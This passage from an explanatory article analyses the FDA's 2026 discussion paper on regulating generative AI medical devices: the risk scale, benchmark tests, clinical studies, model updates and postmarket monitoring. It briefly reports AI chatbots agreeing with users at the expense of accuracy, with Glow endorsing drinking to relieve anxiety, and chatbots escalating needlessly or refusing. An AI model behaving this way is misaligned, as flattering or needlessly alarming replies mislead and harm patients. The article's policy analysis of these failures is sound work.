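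Michelle Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, told the meeting that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. It still appears not to have authorised one. UpDoc's clearance is for insulin, Therabot was in beta testing in July 2026, and Limbic can offer Unpacked only because TEMPO participants do not need authorisation first.

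### The two axes

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on 18 August 2026. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is not draft guidance, does not propose a change of policy, and does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it discusses. The paper has 26 questions for the public, with comments due by 19 October 2026.

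The FDA's proposed scale has two axes. The first is what a function does: give information without directing anyone, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act on its own. The second is how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces several of the FDA's examples.

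| Example | What the function does | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Directs an action | Limited |
| Advising whether chest pain needs the emergency department | Directs an action | Severe |
| Advising how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs an action | Severe |
| Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts on its own | Less severe than for stroke |
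| Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts on its own | Severe |

The FDA uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of information that does not direct anyone to act. The scale rightly treats insulin advice as dangerous even though the patient injects the dose herself. If Doctronic's chatbot is a device, renewing an anticoagulant prescription in phase three of the Utah pilot would fall near the same corner of the scale as the stroke treatment, because no doctor would normally read the request first.

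*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a post on a law firm's blog, compares the scale to the standard method of multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. In this comparison, more autonomy raises the probability of harm because it means less oversight. That is usually right, but oversight reduces the probability only when the supervisor catches mistakes. A tired clinician who approves 200 insulin doses in an afternoon may add less safety than a well-tested limit on how much each dose can change.

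Therapy also fits the first axis poorly. When Glow told a participant that drinking to relieve anxiety made sense, he could easily have taken the reply as permission, even though it did not direct him to do anything. Therapists influence people largely through what they endorse and what they question. Regulators who looked only for instructions could place a therapy chatbot much too low on the scale.

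The scale also applies only to medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain which generative functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the scale would require, or how the scale relates to the three existing device classes. These omissions matter in practice. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 that gives personalised wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no FDA submission.

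### Disclaimers, drift and needless alarms

The FDA discusses several factors that can move a function up the risk scale, including who uses it. The same output may be riskier for a patient than for a clinician because patients may be less able to judge whether it is reliable (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A generalist may likewise be less able to judge it than a specialist.

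Advice can also direct a patient without containing the word "should". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree, with outputs becoming more directive as they become more specific, personal or action-oriented. Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. For example, Tessa's calorie target would still be a specific target with any disclaimer.

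A chatbot's answers can become more directive as a conversation goes on. A patient might ask what long-acting insulin does, then whether a fasting reading of 190 is high, then whether two more units would help. The first answer only gives her information, but the third could change her dose. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the FDA is therefore considering whole conversations that patients might realistically have. This would prevent a company from classifying its chatbot by harmless opening questions alone.

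The FDA counts excessive escalation as a harm too. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would never miss a heart attack, but it would cause unnecessary care and anxiety, and patients would gradually stop believing it. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a false alarm cuts a client off from Grow's coach.

### Ten elements to test

The FDA compares its proposed tests to the way clinicians earn their credentials. Examiners test a new doctor's knowledge and judgement on a selection of cases, and senior colleagues then watch her work. Similarly, a device would first go through benchmarking, a large set of standard tests without patients, and then clinical confirmation in more realistic conditions.

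Innolitics lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover. The company and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk.

| Group | Element | Examples of what to test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | Time to escalation as a situation develops; too much reassurance |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Attempts to trick or manipulate the device; needless refusals |
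| Safety | Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; settling on an answer too soon |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Dose calculations, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording |
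| Generalisability | Reliability | Repeated runs, paraphrases, long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Dialects, accents, levels of literacy |
| Agents only | Acting in several steps | Noticing a tool's errors; human checks before irreversible actions |

Two invented tests show how these elements might work. For an insulin adviser, testers could record people with many accents reading out their glucose values, and compare each dose the device gives with the dose the clinician's rule gives for the true value. One person should report 6.2, a normal reading in millimoles per litre (about 112 mg/dL). The device should ask which unit she means, because if it records 62 mg/dL, it will treat the reading as hypoglycaemia. Others should report dangerously low readings. The device would need to record about 3,000 of these without a mistake for testers to be 95% confident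 that it misrecords fewer than one in 1,000.

A test for a therapy chatbot has to be a long conversation. A simulated patient might talk about poor sleep for 20 messages, mention that he has given away his guitar, and 10 messages later write that his family would manage without him. Testers would note when the chatbot first asks directly about suicide, and repeat the conversation 100 times in different words. In a matching conversation, the patient would give away his guitar because he is moving to a smaller flat. Escalating that case would count as an error, so a chatbot could not pass by escalating every case.

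Excessive agreement is not among the ten elements as Innolitics lists them, although too much reassurance comes close. The omission is surprising because Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, had told the advisory committee that agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy was one of two major weaknesses of language models. Excessive agreement was also the main fault in Glow and one of the two faults that Grow corrected in its coach.

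The FDA wants companies to test the finished device that patients will use, not the foundation model alone. Limbic's study supports this approach, because four models that differed in quality when tested alone performed similarly inside its software. People grading the answers should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. A language model could do the grading if it met the same condition, though a grader of the same kind as the device may miss the errors the device makes.

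Shared tests would let the FDA compare one company's results with another's. But once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass because it has seen the answers. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA is asking whether outside organisations could keep test sets secret. This seems necessary for any benchmark that many companies use.

Lenz makes the more basic criticism that the FDA does not discuss how a company should describe what a device is supposed to do when its outputs vary. A pass mark should follow from that description. Writing one will be harder for therapy than for insulin, because the insulin rule gives one correct dose, while the team that tested Glow had no standard definition of an appropriate reply.

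### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Benchmarks cannot fully show how a device performs with real patients, so the FDA describes five further kinds of study, in order of increasing rigour:

- retrospective evaluation, in which researchers run the device on what real patients said or recorded in the past
- shadow deployment, in which the device runs during real care but nobody treating the patient sees its output
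- standardised patient interactions, in which trained actors play patients
- clinician adjudication, in which clinicians judge how the device handled real cases
- a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial

The FDA would not require a prospective study of every device. For a device that gives insulin advice, cheaper methods could be quite informative. Researchers could give it patients' past glucose readings and check every dose it recommends without putting anyone at risk.

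They are much less informative about therapy, because each message from the patient depends on the previous reply. If the chatbot would have answered an old message differently from the human therapist, the rest of the transcript doesn't show what the patient would have written next. Shadow deployment has the same limitation. Both methods test one reply at a time and would miss a chatbot that drifts over 40 exchanges. Actors can hold a whole conversation, but tests with them can't show whether the chatbot relieves depression. For a chatbot that claims to treat depression, a randomised trial is therefore hard to avoid.

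What a device is compared with could matter as much as the type of study. According to WSGR, the FDA is considering comparisons with a reference answer, a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician's performance. The agency also asks whether companies should sometimes compare the device with what patients would get without it, which may be a long wait or nothing. That comparison is fair for people who have no other care, but it sets a low standard. Once a product that is only better than nothing is on the market, a health plan could offer it to people who now see a therapist. Members of the advisory committee were similarly concerned that poorer patients would get chatbots while others kept human therapists.

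### When the supplier changes the model

The FDA suggests using the original test results as a baseline. If the model, the instructions or the filters changed, the company would repeat the tests and compare the scores. A predetermined change control plan might cover some changes, but a company can hardly describe an update that its supplier has not yet designed.

A company may not know that the model behind its device has been updated. In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA that companies rerun a fixed test every night to detect unannounced changes. If a test of 500 cases normally produced ten failures and then produced twenty, the company would have good reason to investigate. Rare failures are much harder to detect this way. If the rate of dangerous replies rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a 500-case test would still find none on about six nights in ten.

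Contracts can help, for example by requiring the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available while the device company tests the new one. The FDA also proposes letting suppliers voluntarily send it a confidential file about a foundation model. The file might cover the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare, results for different patient groups, and the supplier's commitments to give notice of updates. With the supplier's permission, device companies could refer to the file without seeing the trade secrets in it. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its own device was safe.

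This would be useful to a small company that cannot answer the FDA's questions about somebody else's model. But the FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". Because the file would be confidential, it also would not help the patients and prescribers whom the committee wanted the label to inform. The most valuable part is the supplier's promise to give notice before an update, but a device company can use that only if the supplier makes the promise to the company too.

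### Less evidence before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most contentious question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). Companies would repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and how to test those systems.

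Innolitics strongly supports the trade and has said it will file a comment. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of the product in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to device companies, so it would benefit from a cheaper route to market, but it is right that a trial provides weaker evidence about a product once its model has been replaced.

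Consumer advocates had already objected at the 2025 hearing. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later. He wanted companies to study how a model's behaviour changes before the FDA authorises it. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing, and called for randomised trials before authorisation. Jacobson suggested that developers do the continuous testing while the FDA audits their methods. This would need fewer FDA staff, but developers could lose sales if they found faults.

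24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that in December 2025 the American Hospital Association asked the FDA to concentrate monitoring on higher-risk devices and to address the resources that monitoring would require. The association was responding to an earlier request about AI devices in general. Its concern about resources applies even more to generative devices, because somebody has to read the conversations.

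Trials also expose people to risk. If a therapy chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000, it will harm about three of its first 3,000 users, whether they are trial participants or customers. But a trial has informed consent, ethics review and researchers who can stop it. It can also include a comparison group. Without one, nobody could tell whether six suicide attempts among 3,000 users were more than would have happened anyway.

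The trade is therefore more reasonable for some devices than for others. If an insulin adviser begins to misrecord numbers, a comparison with the patient's connected meter will reveal the error within days, and the next dose can usually be corrected. Harm from a therapy chatbot may take months to appear, may never be traced to the chatbot, and may be irreversible. For therapy chatbots, the FDA should at least require a randomised trial of effectiveness before sale and rely on monitoring only for harms too rare to detect in a trial of affordable size. It should also agree with the company beforehand on a failure rate at which sales stop, because otherwise monitoring may record the harm without limiting it.

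Authorisation could also make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. Abrams warned that companies may cite an FDA authorisation in their defence when an autonomous device hurts someone. Jacobson told the committee that developers should be primarily responsible for harm their tool directly causes. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organisations using the tools currently bear the liability in most cases. If the FDA authorises devices on less evidence, a company should not be able to cite that authorisation as proof that its product was safe.

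The FDA may not accept some uncertainty about effectiveness in return for data collected after sale, even if it decides that it could. Lenz notes that existing guidance already lets the device centre do this, but that in her firm's experience the centre has been reluctant to. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. But the FDA linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting AI medical products to market faster, which may make the agency more willing this time.

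Formal guidance could take years. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and a plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. Meanwhile, the agency set policy through individual decisions, accepting the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had expressly authorised them. A single decision could be just as influential for AI therapy, because if the FDA granted De Novo classification to a generative AI therapy device, competitors could cite it as their predicate, as later apps did with reSET.
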